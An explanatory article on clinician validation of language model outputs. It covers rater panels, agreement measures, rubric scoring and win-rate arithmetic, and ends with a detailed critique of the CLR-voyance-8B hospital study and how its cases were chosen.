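# Clinician validation of language model outputs: cases, raters, blinded rounds and agreement

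## How clinicians judge a language model's output

In clinician validation, physicians judge what a language model writes about patients or to them. A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that produces text in response to a request. It can answer a patient's question, summarize a hospital stay or list possible diagnoses. In a validation study, researchers show physicians a set of the model's outputs and record their opinions in a fixed format. Each of these physicians is called a rater, and all the raters in a study make up its panel.

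Many medical benchmarks can be scored without a panel of clinicians. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a set scoring rule, and when the questions come from a licensing exam with four or five options each, a computer can mark the answers against a key. Patients ask open-ended questions, which can have more sound answers than any key lists. The notes to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version of a well-known medical benchmark for a UK government testing toolkit, give an example. A 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes writes that her doctor wants to start her on insulin. She is scared of needles and worried about low blood sugar, and she asks what she should know. One sound reply could open with how fine modern needles are. Another could mostly cover the warning signs of low blood sugar, or ask what other medicines she takes before advising anything.

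In *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022) had clinicians judge the model's answers instead of having a computer measure how closely each one resembled a stored answer. The stored answers in existing question sets often came from librarians or automated tools, and the researchers thought medicine needed a more nuanced judgement than a similarity score because mistakes can injure people.

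A single physician's judgment cannot serve as an answer key. In *ClinAlign* (2026), a project that trains models on clinicians' preferences, three physicians each picked the better of two answers to the same question. All three agreed 55.2% of the time and split two to one on the rest. Random choices would all match 25% of the time, so the physicians were clearly responding to something in the answers. But when they split, the physician in the minority was not necessarily wrong. One of the three may have missed an error, or both answers may be defensible and the raters may value thoroughness and brevity differently. With only one rater per output, nobody would notice the disagreement.

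### From Med-PaLM to HealthBench

These studies took their present form with Med-PaLM, a Google model adapted to medicine. In 2022 Singhal and colleagues had nine clinicians from the UK, the US and India rate answers to 140 consumer health questions on twelve points, including agreement with scientific consensus and possible harm. In May 2023 Singhal, Tu and colleagues tested the successor model, Med-PaLM 2, in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, and added direct comparisons between pairs of answers to 1,066 questions. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, changed the physicians' role by having them write the marking criteria, which a second language model then applied.

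Many later studies copy or criticise HealthBench. To build it, Rahul Arora and colleagues at OpenAI assembled 5,000 conversations between a model and either a layperson or a health professional, and filtered them for relevance, realism and self-consistency. Physicians then wrote a rubric for each conversation, which lists criteria and assigns points to each. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests that includes HealthBench, reports 48,562 distinct criteria and 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties. The HealthBench Consensus subset has 3,671 conversations and uses 34 standard criteria that several physicians validated, covering critical behaviour such as sending a patient to hospital in an emergency. The HealthBench Hard subset has 1,000 conversations on which the leading models of the time scored below 32%.

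OpenAI also needed to know whether its automated grader marked as a doctor would, so 186 of the 262 physicians supplied 60,896 judgements of their own. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that they disagreed with one another on 22.5% of the cases.

### One study, step by step

Suppose a clinic wants to know whether a model's replies to patients are good enough to send. Researchers give the model a case, which can be any input, such as a patient's message about insulin. The model writes an output. Before anyone reads the output, the researchers blind it by removing whatever would reveal which model or person wrote it. A rater reads the case and the output and gives a verdict in the form the study prescribes, such as 4 out of 5 for accuracy. A second rater judges the same output without seeing the first verdict.

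After the raters have judged all the cases, the researchers compute inter-rater agreement, which measures how consistently different raters gave the same output the same verdict. They usually report it as kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance given how often the raters use each verdict, or, for numerical scores, as an intraclass correlation (ICC). When two raters differ, the researchers can keep both verdicts, take a majority, or adjudicate, which means settling the difference by discussion or with another rater. They draw a conclusion about the model only after this step.

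Real studies skip steps, which weakens their conclusions. In the main Med-PaLM ratings, only one clinician judged each answer, so agreement could not be measured. The team had relied on a pilot round in which three clinicians rated the same answers until their approaches converged. For Med-PaLM 2, the researchers collected three ratings per answer on the 140 questions and found kappa above 0.6 on all twelve points. Yet the result that made the news, that physicians preferred the model's answers to other physicians' answers, came from the paired comparisons, for which Singhal and colleagues did not assess how much raters varied.

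### Rater, comparator, author

For that last result, some physicians wrote answers and others judged them. In many studies, a third group decides what a correct answer must contain. The word "physicians" covers all three, so readers have to work out which group each number describes.

Raters judge outputs. A comparator is a physician or another model whose answers the raters judge alongside those of the model under test. A reference author writes the answer that graders will treat as correct, or the criteria they will use in its place. In *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026), for instance, clinicians wrote "golden answers" to five tasks and drew 184 criteria from them, so that the standard would not come from a model's own output. Raters can also become reference authors. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that physicians have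 reviewed more than 700,000 example responses and that their feedback becomes rubrics.

Confusing the roles clinicians play in an evaluation can mislead readers. HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026, tests models on 525 tasks from clinicians' work. Physicians wrote the rubric for scoring answers, and physicians with the relevant specialty also answered the tasks as a comparison, with no time limit and with internet access but without AI. According to Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, the physicians' answers scored 43.7 out of 100, against 59.0 for the GPT-5.4 model inside OpenAI's product for clinicians. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a set of teaching slides for clinicians, calls the physicians' answers "the gold standard against which AI systems are measured", but the standard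 was the rubric, which is why those answers could score as low as 43.7.

A physician's score on the original HealthBench measures how much of a checklist their typed reply covered, not how well they grade. Inspect Evals lists a score of 0.13 for physicians working without AI, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.60. Headlines such as The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* are based on scores of this kind. Inferring from these scores that doctors are wrong 87% of the time, or that they are unqualified to grade a model that scores higher than they do, would be a worse version of the same mistake.

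*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark that also uses physician-written rubrics, found a similar gap when physicians did the marking. Physicians from top-tier Chinese hospitals answered 285 cases, and an independent group of physicians marked each answer against 30 criteria. The answers met 2,904 of the 8,550 criteria, or 34%. Harsh automated grading of human prose may explain part of the gap, but a likelier explanation is that people who have not seen a checklist write down what they think the reader needs and stop. In the Med-PaLM 2 study, the physicians' answers had a median length of 337.5 characters, compared with 794 for the model's.

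When one person holds two roles in a study, the separation between those roles matters. Three of the Med-PaLM 2 raters had earlier written some of the physicians' answers, but none rated their own, and eight to ten weeks passed between writing and rating. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, had clinicians review the rubric and grade the models' answers in the same session to reduce their reading time. The paper rightly lists this as a limitation. A clinician who has just approved a criterion knows its intended meaning and will grade by it even where the wording is loose, whereas an outside panel would have only the wording.

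### What a verdict can look like

Raters can score an output on separate dimensions such as accuracy, completeness or possible harm. These scores expose trade-offs that a single overall grade would hide. When Google's researchers tuned their earlier model, Flan-PaLM, into Med-PaLM, the share of answers that missed important information fell from 47.2% to 15.1%, but the share with inappropriate or incorrect content rose from 16.1% to 18.7%.

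Scores on rating scales often cluster near the top. In *From Passive to Proactive* (2025), a study of software that interviews patients before a consultation, 18 physicians scored 40 samples from 1 to 5, and every average was above 4.45. This leaves almost no room to measure improvement. The paper also interprets its low standard deviations, from 0.10 to 0.22, as consistent agreement among the raters. That cannot be right if the physicians gave whole-number scores, because scores of 4 and 5 that average 4.48 have a standard deviation of at least about 0.5. In that case, the reported figures must describe the spread of averages, which can be close together even when individual raters differ considerably.

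Met/not-met marks are easier for the rater, who only has to decide, for example, whether the reply tells the woman with diabetes to carry glucose tablets. The marks show exactly what an output lacks, and anyone can check each one later. But they miss whatever the rubric's writer left out, including dangerous sentences that nobody foresaw. The score also depends on how much weight the writer gives each criterion. Zheng and colleagues weight all 30 of their criteria equally and acknowledge that this ignores that some errors are more serious than others. HealthBench does assign different weights, but *GAPS* (2025), a rival benchmark, objects that people chose them without a transparent rationale for ranking one element above another. GAPS instead generates criteria automatically from clinical guidelines. This ties each criterion to published evidence, but guidelines vary by country, and someone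 still has to choose among them.

In a preference comparison, the rater sees two outputs for the same case and says which is better, sometimes with the option of a tie. People find this easier than assigning a number, and it picks up smaller differences. When physicians rated answers one at a time, they could not clearly separate Med-PaLM 2's answers from those of physicians. When they compared answers in pairs, they favoured the model's on eight of nine criteria, and judged that its answer better reflected medical consensus 72.9% of the time. The physicians' answers did better on the ninth criterion, inaccurate or irrelevant content. Some of the extra sensitivity came from the larger sample, since the paired test used 1,066 questions and the single ratings used 140. Singhal and colleagues concede that the model may also have benefited from giving longer answers.

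A preference between two outputs doesn't show whether either is acceptable, since one of two dangerous answers can still be preferred. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues (2025) added a "none" button for cases where neither output is acceptable. Another solution is to collect both separate ratings and preferences. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), evaluators scored the diagnoses and management plans of Google's AMIE system and of the primary care physician separately, then compared the two side by side.

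The remaining form is a flag, which the rater uses to mark an output as potentially harmful or as containing something made up. Flags address the problems hospitals fear most. In the 2022 study, clinicians judged that 29.7% of Flan-PaLM's answers could lead to harm, against 5.8% for Med-PaLM and 6.5% for the clinicians' own answers. The drop from Flan-PaLM to Med-PaLM is large enough to believe, but the difference between Med-PaLM and the clinicians is too small, because on 140 questions it comes to about eight answers against nine, each judged by one person. A flag also depends on the rater noticing the problem. An invented blood result looks like any other to someone who doesn't check it against the chart, so a low count of fabrications may mean that the model made few or that the raters were too rushed to catch them.

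### Turning a rubric into a score

Studies in the HealthBench style combine met/not-met marks with flags by giving faults negative weights. Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026), in *CLR-voyance*, a study of hospital decision support, use weights from −10 to +10. The score for one output is

$$\text{score} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\text{sum of the weights of all criteria met}}{\text{sum of the positive weights}}\right)$$

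where "clip" means that a result below 0 becomes 0 and a result above 1 becomes 1. To "meet" a negative criterion is to commit the fault that it describes.

Suppose a rubric has three positive criteria worth 10, 6 and 4 points, and one negative criterion worth −8 for recommending a drug to which the patient is allergic. An output that meets the first two criteria but also recommends the drug scores (10 + 6 − 8)/20 = 0.40. Without that error, it would score 0.80. An output that meets only the 4-point criterion and recommends the drug scores (4 − 8)/20 = −0.20, which is clipped to 0.

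The denominator leaves out the negative weights, so a reply earns nothing for avoiding a fault. This is sensible, because otherwise an empty reply would earn points for inventing nothing. But the size of the penalty depends on the weight the rubric's author chose. The rubric in the insulin example has 22 positive points and takes off 8 for fabricated clinical information. A reply that covers everything but makes something up scores 14/22, or 0.64. A truthful reply that explains why insulin is needed and how to monitor blood sugar, but doesn't mention needles or consulting a doctor on doses, scores only 12/22, or 0.55, though many clinicians would rank it above the first.

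Studies also differ over when to clip negative scores to zero. Nagar and colleagues clip each case, which limits how much one very bad answer can lower a model's average. Inspect Evals allows negative scores for single cases and clips only the average. If two outputs score −0.20 and 0.80, the average is 0.40 when each case is clipped and 0.30 when only the average is.

Averages can also overstate a model's performance by rewarding scattered, minor successes. Zheng and colleagues therefore give an output no credit until it meets 10 of the 30 criteria, a threshold based on the average for the physicians they used as a comparison. An output that meets 15 criteria then scores 6/21, about 29%, instead of the 50% it would get from a plain average. The eleven models they tested met 39.6% to 52.1% of the criteria on average, but scored only 17.8% to 32.9% under the threshold rule.

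Long answers have an advantage under any of these rules, because each additional sentence is another chance to meet a criterion. According to Inspect Evals, 39% of HealthBench's criteria concern completeness, a larger share than concern accuracy. Nagar and colleagues used the rubric score as the reward when training their own model, and its outputs grew to about 8,300 characters, compared with about 3,000 for GPT-5. They regard the extra length as thorough listing of clinical steps rather than padding. They may be right, but a busy ward doctor might not care about the distinction. HealthBench Professional deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000.

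### Win rates and ties

Researchers usually summarise preference comparisons as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters preferred a given model. To interpret a win rate, readers also need to know how the researchers handled ties. Kocaman and colleagues compared a small medical model with OpenAI's GPT-4o at summarising clinical text. On factual accuracy, raters preferred the medical model in 47% of cases and GPT-4o in 25%, and rated them equal in 22%. In the remaining 6%, they presumably chose "none".

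Counted over all comparisons, the medical model's win rate is 47%. If ties count as half a win for each side, it becomes 58%. If the researchers drop every comparison without a winner, it becomes 47/72, or 65%. The paper's abstract uses yet another form, the ratio between the two models' wins, and reports that doctors preferred the medical model "45% to 92% more often" across tasks and dimensions; on this measure 47 against 25 is 88% more often. All of these are correct descriptions of the same verdicts. (Kocaman and colleagues work for the company that trained the medical model, so the figures are better evidence about arithmetic than about which model to buy.)

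Dropping ties from a win rate shows only which model wins when raters see a difference, and it makes a lead look larger as ties become more common. A model that wins 6 comparisons, loses 2 and ties 92 has a win rate of 75% once the ties are dropped. Counting ties in the denominator can make a lead look like a loss, because a model can win fewer than half of the comparisons and still be ahead. A win rate of 47% is a narrow loss if raters had to choose, but a comfortable lead if the other model won 25% and the rest were ties.

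## A hospital study with two specialties, senior and junior raters, and three rounds

In May 2026 Nagar and colleagues published a study in which two pairs of doctors compared the same model with OpenAI's GPT-5. The two orthopaedic surgeons preferred the model in 85.6% of their verdicts, and the two family-medicine clinicians preferred it in 48.0%. The researchers also published the raters' instructions, pictures of the screens and counts of the choices, so readers can check how much the two figures depend on the model and how much on the raters and the procedure.

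### The model, the cases and the raters

The model, CLR-voyance-8B, is meant to help hospital doctors decide what to do next for a patient already on the ward. The team, led from the cloud-computing arm of the hardware maker ASUS, made it by further training Qwen3-8B, a small open model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

Each case starts from the anonymised record of a hospital stay. The researchers cut the record at a random point and gave the model only what came before the cut. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, read the whole record, including the patient's later care, and wrote a question, a reference answer and a rubric. One test item concerns a surgical patient with prescriptions for four painkillers, including ketorolac and the opioid hydromorphone. The question asks how to limit side effects while controlling the pain. The reference answer recommends checking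 kidney function, watching for slowed breathing, reviewing how long the patient has taken ketorolac and planning a switch from injections to tablets. The rubric awards 10 points for identifying the risks of the two drugs and 5 for referring to the patient's own prescriptions. CLR-voyance-8B handled the pharmacology well but lost those 5 points.

Four physicians judged the answers, in two specialty cohorts. A specialty cohort is a group of raters from one specialty together with the cases chosen for them. The two surgeons had the "spine" cases and the two family-medicine clinicians the "obesity" cases. The names come from the keywords that the researchers used to pick cases, so a patient in the obesity cohort could be in hospital for something else. Each cohort had a senior and a junior rater. (The researchers call all four board-certified but describe the junior surgeon as a resident or fellow,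 which is odd, because doctors usually gain certification after residency.)

The study paired a senior rater with a junior one, but its published results don't show whether experience changes the verdicts. Although the analysis plan called for separate results for the two, the published tables label the raters only R1 and R2, in alphabetical order of their usernames, to protect their identities. Readers therefore can't tell which was the senior.

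### What the raters saw and did

In the preference round, raters compared CLR-voyance-8B's answer separately with answers from GPT-5, the open medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, and the original Qwen3-8B. The screen showed the patient's history up to the cut as a series of cards, followed by the question. Raters also saw the reference answer, with an amber notice that an AI had written it with full access to the patient's future. Another panel, marked "not visible to models", listed what had happened to the patient afterwards. The two answers appeared side by side in random order without model names, and raters chose A, B or a tie. They had to finish all three comparisons before moving to the next case.

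In the rubric-editing round, raters saw the same patient material and the machine-written rubric, while the software hid the model's answer. Their instructions were to think of the step as designing an exam. They had to mark every criterion as suitable or not suitable, and could reword, reorder or add criteria. They could not see or change the points.

The grading round followed directly for each case. The software locked the rubric and showed CLR-voyance-8B's answer without naming the model. Raters then marked each criterion accurate or not accurate and could type a reason. They graded no other model's answers, so the marks can't be used to compare models.

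Raters could also see the reference answer, which showed what the hospital did, and this may have favoured CLR-voyance-8B in the preference round. An answer that lists many possible steps is more likely to include the one the hospital took. Qwen3-32B wrote both the reference answers and the rubrics used to reward CLR-voyance-8B in training, so a rater who looked for the answer closest to the reference would have favoured a model trained to satisfy Qwen3-32B's rubrics. In a summary of the protocol, Nagar and colleagues say that reviewers saw only the history and the two answers, and judged usefulness, safety and clarity. The summary is probably wrong, because their screenshot shows the reference answer above the two responses and their detailed description has a single overall choice.

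The blinding had another weakness. CLR-voyance-8B's answer appeared in all three comparisons for each case, so an attentive rater could have worked out which answer came from the model under test. The instructions had already stated that raters would be comparing "our model response" with others.

The researchers also contradict themselves about the order of the rounds. In the main text, the preference round comes first, so that raters can get used to the model's typical errors before they edit rubrics. In the appendix and the raters' instructions, rubric editing and grading come first. The instructions are probably the better guide, since the raters worked from them. If so, raters had already graded CLR-voyance-8B's answers before they saw the blinded comparisons, which used the same cases. A surgeon who had just marked an answer line by line might well recognise it. The opposite order has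 a milder problem, because raters would have read the model's answers before the editing screen hid them.

### Who won

The table shows CLR-voyance-8B's reported win rates with 95% confidence intervals, and its wins in the pairs where both raters picked the same winner.

| CLR-voyance-8B against | Spine: win rate | Spine: wins in agreed pairs | Obesity: win rate | Obesity: wins in agreed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
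| GPT-5 | 85.6% (78–91) | 24 of 24 | 48.0% (41–55) | 10 of 27 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | 94.2% (88–97) | 30 of 30 | 82.2% (76–87) | 60 of 61 |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.5% (82–94) | 24 of 25 | 62.7% (56–69) | 35 of 48 |

Nagar and colleagues give two contradictory accounts of which verdicts the win rates count. In one passage of the appendix, they say the rates cover every decisive verdict, meaning all but ties. In another, they say the rates cover only the pairs on which both raters agreed, so disagreements don't affect them. The second account can't be right, because the surgeons' agreed pairs give a win rate over GPT-5 of 100%. The first fits much better. The published counts imply about 118 decisive verdicts on the GPT-5 pairs in the spine cohort and 204 in the obesity cohort, and 101 and 98 wins would produce the reported 85.6% and 48.0%. But the first account doesn't reproduce the whole table either.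 By the same counts, the obesity win rate over HuatuoGPT-o1-7B could be at most 80.8%, but the table gives 82.2%.

The number of pairs is also uncertain. The main text reports 1,000, but an appendix table lists 594, of which 268 are spine and 326 are obesity. The 1,000 is probably a count of verdicts, since a pair with two raters produces two verdicts and the listed pairs would produce 989. But another table shows only 97 obesity pairs with two raters, while the appendix table that lists the pairs shows 295.

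Only one surgeon judged 168 of the 268 spine pairs, including 53 of the 86 that compared CLR-voyance-8B with GPT-5. Both surgeons judged the other 33 GPT-5 pairs. They both chose CLR-voyance-8B in 24 and picked opposite winners in 8, and in the remaining pair a surgeon chose a tie. They never both chose GPT-5, so the surgeons' preference for CLR-voyance-8B looks real, though its exact size is uncertain.

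The obesity result is stranger. A win rate of 48.0% looks like parity, and Nagar and colleagues describe it that way. But both clinicians judged 97 of the GPT-5 pairs, and in 69 of them they picked opposite winners. Each of those pairs gives one win to each side and so pulls the rate towards 50%, whatever the answers were like. Two people tossing coins would have disagreed about half the time. Disagreeing in 69 of 97 suggests that the two clinicians leaned in opposite directions. If their choices were otherwise independent, the counts fit one clinician choosing CLR-voyance-8B about 80% of the time and the other about 13%. The average of those two describes neither of them. (The paper does give win rates for each rater, but only on agreed pairs, where the two must be identical.)

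In the 27 pairs where the clinicians agreed, GPT-5 won 17, or 63%. That isn't enough to show that GPT-5 was better, since chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time. Still, the result gives little support to the paper's concluding claim that clinicians prefer CLR-voyance-8B to all three rivals "on aggregate".

The confidence intervals make these results look more certain than they are. They treat the verdicts as independent, although many concern the same patients and all come from just two people per cohort. The intervals show roughly how much the rate might change if the same raters judged more cases. It could change much more with a different pair of family doctors.

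### Long answers and quick verdicts

CLR-voyance-8B's answers are much longer than GPT-5's. In the spine cohort, the longer answer won 78 of the 79 agreed pairs with a decisive verdict (98.7%). In the obesity cohort, the longer answer won 77.9% of such pairs, but only 37.0% when the comparison was with GPT-5.

We can't tell from these figures whether the raters preferred CLR-voyance-8B's answers or just longer ones. In five of the six comparisons, the longer answer won as many agreed pairs as CLR-voyance-8B did, and in the sixth the counts differ by one. In the limitations section, Nagar and colleagues give lower figures for the longer answer, 88.9% for spine and 64.3% for obesity. These are close to the averages of the model's three reported win rates in each cohort, 89.8% and 64.3%, so they probably cover all decisive verdicts and not just those on agreed pairs. The researchers also say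 that, after controlling for length, the model keeps its lead in every comparison except the one with GPT-5 in obesity. They refer readers to an appendix for the results, but it has no length-controlled win rates.

The surgeons also decided quickly, with median times of 13.2 and 18.5 seconds, compared with 54.9 and 35.5 seconds for the family-medicine clinicians. If the answers were of typical length, a GPT-5 comparison contained about 11,300 characters, or roughly 1,800 words, not counting the patient's history. Reading that much would take about seven minutes at an ordinary pace.

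Some of the speed has an innocent explanation, since a rater who had read the case and CLR-voyance-8B's answer for the first comparison had only one new answer to read for each of the next two. A tenth of one surgeon's verdicts took more than five minutes, but three quarters of each surgeon's took less than a minute. The table has 79 verdicts for each surgeon, the same as the number of pairs on which the raters agreed, so the timings seem to cover only those pairs.

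In 15 seconds, a rater can easily see which answer is longer and has more headings, but checking whether a drug dose suits the patient's kidney function takes longer. The surgeons' verdicts may therefore largely reflect a first impression of thoroughness. The longer answers may really have been better, but an experiment would have to vary length and content separately to show it. For example, the researchers could have asked CLR-voyance-8B for answers no longer than GPT-5's and repeated the comparison.

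Quick decisions also weaken the evidence that the questions were sound. Raters could reject any case as invalid by typing a reason. They rejected none of the 230 rated cases in the rubric rounds. In the preference round, they rejected one pair because of its question and two because of a model's answer. Nagar and colleagues call this direct validation of the way they built the task. But rejecting a dubious question took more effort than accepting it, because the rater had to write an explanation, so a busy rater would probably accept most dubious questions.

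### Editing the rubrics

The raters reviewed 230 cases from 101 patients, counting a case twice if two raters reviewed it. They reviewed about 2,500 criteria in total. The surgeons marked 16.9% of the machine-written criteria as not relevant, while the family-medicine clinicians marked 6.0%.

The surgeons made all 38 rewordings and all 30 additions, and the family-medicine clinicians made none. One surgeon, whom the paper calls Spine R1, made 33 of the rewordings and all of the additions. The other surgeon made five rewordings, mostly about one type of antidepressant used for pain. Nagar and colleagues attribute the difference between the specialties to "specialty conservatism" among the family-medicine clinicians and to surgeons' willingness to rewrite what they consider wrong. But one surgeon who edits heavily would explain it just as well, since the study would contain only five edits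 without Spine R1.

Eight of the additions required the model to recommend examining the patient first, and seven required it to recognise that the patient had just had surgery, for instance by mentioning how to prevent blood clots. A surgeon would expect both, but a rubric written by a model can miss them.

The researchers report that CLR-voyance-8B satisfied 25 of the 30 added criteria, and infer that the gaps were in the rubric and not in the model. That inference holds only if the surgeon wrote the criteria before seeing the answer. The software hid the answer during editing to keep it from influencing the rubric, but a back arrow let raters return from grading and revise the rubric "in light of the response". The researchers also refer to the response "that prompted the addition". If the surgeon read a good answer and then added criteria for what it contained, the model would meet most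 of them. Overall, the surgeons credited the model with meeting only 55.6% of the accuracy criteria.

Two further claims about the edits are weak. The first, that raters in both cohorts pervasively reordered the criteria to put clinical content first, is based on nearly all sampled rubrics starting with accuracy and completeness. The machine's intended order also started that way, so a rubric with that order may be unedited. The second claim is that raters edited only clinical content and never style. The paper counts all 30 additions under accuracy, but at least three asked for a structured layout.

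The raters also rejected most of the safety penalties, which were criteria with negative points for faults such as unjustified confidence in a diagnosis. They kept 27 of the 71 penalties (38%), compared with 89.1% of the machine-written criteria overall. The instructions described each card as something that "must be present in the answer", and the screen hid the points, so a rater would have had good reason to call a card describing a fault unsuitable. Raters may also have thought the penalties clinically irrelevant. Among the 27 penalties they kept, raters found the fault in the model's answer 14 times.

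The researchers fed the edited rubrics back into the system as examples for the model that writes new ones, and compared the raters' marks with those of automated graders. *ClinAlign* had clinicians do the same kind of editing on 7,034 examples, a far larger set in which one unusually active editor would matter less.

### Opposite views of the same answers

In written feedback, Spine R1, a surgeon, praised the long answers for covering every likely diagnosis and its treatment, which let the doctor choose among them. The surgeon also gave a legal reason: "missing something is medical negligence". Obesity R1, a family-medicine clinician, complained that the main point often came after several paragraphs and wanted the answer first. This clinician also thought it unwise to send patients for every possible test when resources are limited, and suggested listing the less useful tests as optional.

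Both positions are reasonable, and they could lead two careful doctors to opposite verdicts on the same text. The specialties also differed in the grading round. The two surgeons marked 91.3% of the communication criteria as met, against 67.0% for the family-medicine clinicians, but only 55.6% of the accuracy criteria, against 75.8%. The surgeons preferred CLR-voyance-8B by a wide margin, yet found it less accurate than the family-medicine clinicians did, though the two groups graded different cases.

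Obesity R1 also recorded objective faults. In about a third of this rater's cases, the model's reasoning leaked into the answer, with phrases such as "Okay lets tackle". Ten cases had stray Chinese characters. In fourteen cases, the model described a 45-year-old man having a heart attack when the patient was a woman in her seventies. The researchers suspect that Qwen3-8B had memorised a case and kept repeating it.

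The paper counts 37 comments about fabrications in the obesity cohort and none in the spine cohort, although Spine R1 noted that the model had given a 91-year-old patient's age as 45. The same model wrote the answers for both cohorts, so the surgeons probably saw more fabrications than they wrote down. Obesity R1 wrote most of the study's comments (275 of 387 according to one part of the paper, nearly all of 343 according to another), while the second family-medicine clinician wrote one.

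Nagar and colleagues argue that neither cohort is wrong and that each gives an internally consistent signal about quality. To preserve both signals, they suggest training models for different kinds of user and letting clinicians control how much the model writes. They are right to report the cohorts separately, because pooling the GPT-5 verdicts would give a win rate of about 62% and hide both the surgeons' strong preference and the disagreement between the family-medicine clinicians.

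But the evidence doesn't support calling the obesity cohort "internally consistent", because its members chose opposite winners in most of their GPT-5 comparisons. If one of them did favour CLR-voyance-8B about 80% of the time, that clinician was closer to the surgeons than to their own specialty colleague. The views that the researchers attribute to two specialties come mainly from two clinicians who commented at length. This objection doesn't undermine the researchers' proposal to let each clinician choose the answer length, and perhaps strengthens it, since one setting per specialty would not have satisfied both family-medicine clinicians.

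### Whether the raters were independent

The paper doesn't name its raters or say whether any of them was also an author. Its second author, Arun-Kumar Kaliya-Perumal, has a suitable background for a rater, since the Nanyang Technological University profile page *Dr Arun Kumar KALIYA PERUMAL* describes an orthopaedic surgeon with fellowship training in complex spine surgery. Another author belongs to the family medicine department of Taipei Veterans General Hospital. In *uMedSum* (2024), an earlier project with the same lead author and Kaliya-Perumal as a co-author, two unnamed orthopaedic surgeons compared summaries of radiology reports without knowing which method had produced them.

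There is also evidence against the idea that an author served as a rater. The raters were all clinically active at the time of the study, but the last clinical post on Kaliya-Perumal's profile ended in 2019 and the current post is in research. The profile may be incomplete, and the researchers do not say whether any rater was an author, so this remains unclear.

Even if none of the raters was an author, they had ties to the project. Nagar and colleagues describe them as unpaid collaborators in a research programme with the hospital network that uses the model. They may have judged fairly, but they had reason to hope the project would succeed, and weak blinding matters more when raters want a particular result.

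The earlier project also gave its surgeons more useful choices than the CLR-voyance study, where raters had to use the same "tie" button for two good answers and two bad ones. In difficult cases, where a summary had invented something or left out key information, the surgeons preferred the new method 46% of the time and the older one 8%. They found both summaries inadequate in 23% of these cases and both acceptable in 15%.

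Nagar and colleagues acknowledge that their findings cover only two specialties and that some of the preference may reflect length instead of clinical content. They plan to recruit more raters from more specialties and to ask a follow-up question whenever a rater chooses a tie. That question would rarely have come up in this study, as the two raters in a cohort agreed on a tie only twice. The researchers don't list the pairs with a single rater, the speed of the verdicts, the visible reference answer or the dependence on one surgeon's edits as limitations, though all of these appear in the appendices. Agreements with the hospital network prevent them from publishing the raters' individual verdicts, so outsiders can't recalculate the win rates or find out which round came first.

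## Choosing and filtering the cases

The meaning of the hospital study's spine and obesity results depends partly on which patients were in those two cohorts. Before raters see any cases, researchers choose a source of cases, filter it and decide how much information about each patient to show.

### Four kinds of source

A vignette is a short patient story that a clinician writes for a test. It can target a particular skill without putting anyone's privacy at risk. But the writer already knows the diagnosis, and so tends to include findings that point to it and leave out those that don't fit. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a language model that supplied test results for simulated patients. When the model had the diagnosis, it changed 61% of results that had been unexpectedly normal in the real patient to the typical abnormal ones,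 compared with 39% in the comparison condition. A clinician writing a vignette around a known diagnosis could easily do the same.

Published case reports describe real patients with a confirmed diagnosis. Researchers often use the clinicopathological conferences of the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), in which a doctor reasons through a difficult case before learning the diagnosis. Editors pick these cases because they are rare or instructive, so ordinary pneumonia rarely appears. A model may also have been trained on the report, including the diagnosis.

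De-identified hospital records keep the incidental detail of real care. Nagar and colleagues took theirs from MIMIC-IV, a research database of patients at one Boston hospital, which includes laboratory values, prescriptions and transfers between wards. The records omit anything staff didn't write down, such as how ill the patient looked. The team used only two kinds of written notes, discharge summaries and radiology reports, so the ward doctors' daily explanations of their decisions were missing too. The records also don't contain questions, so a language model had to write one for each case.

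The fourth source is real questions from clinicians. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) object that hypothetical questions oversimplify the clinical situation and rest on guesses about what doctors ask. They used questions that US physicians had typed into OpenEvidence, an AI tool for doctors, during one week in June 2026. They excluded questions that might identify a patient, follow-up questions, questions in other languages, and requests for translation, paperwork or summaries. They then sampled 100 questions from each of 36 specialties, half with patient information and half without, and had a model lightly reword them.

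These questions are real, but the researchers partly determined the mix. Equal quotas give a small specialty as many questions as a large one, and dropping follow-ups removes the conversations in which the first answer wasn't enough. Only 620 of the 3,600 sampled questions were rated and entered the final set. A typed question omits most of what the doctor already knew about the patient. Doctors may also take different questions to different tools, and Feng and colleagues suggest this as one reason why a study of queries to a hospital's ChatGPT ranked the systems differently. OpenEvidence ran the data collection for a comparison that included its own product, though under a plan agreed with the researchers.

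### Searching for a word

Nagar and colleagues started with 7,927 hospital admissions held out from training. This set already lacked the rarest conditions, because the team had first picked training admissions until they covered every diagnosis code in the database, then drawn the test set at random from the rest. Any code that occurred in only one admission therefore went into training.

A keyword search of each patient's diagnoses, procedures and notes selected the admissions. An admission entered the spine cohort if the text contained "spine", "orthopaedic" or "orthopedic", and the obesity cohort if it contained "obesity", "obese", "BMI", "bariatric" or "weight loss".

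Hospitals record body mass index (BMI) for all sorts of patients, so a hypothetical man admitted with a heart attack could enter the obesity cohort because someone had noted his BMI. "Weight loss" also matches a cancer patient who is wasting away, or a note that the patient denies weight loss. "Spine" matches the iliac spine, which is part of the hip bone. If the search ignored capitals and accepted parts of words, "submitted" would match "BMI".

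The published results suggest that the filter was loose. The spine cohort had 37 patients and the obesity cohort had 69, but together they had only 101, so five patients must have been in both. One fabrication that raters reported in the obesity cohort was a history of high blood pressure and obesity that did not appear in the patient's record before the cut, so at least one patient was in that cohort without any obesity visible to the raters.

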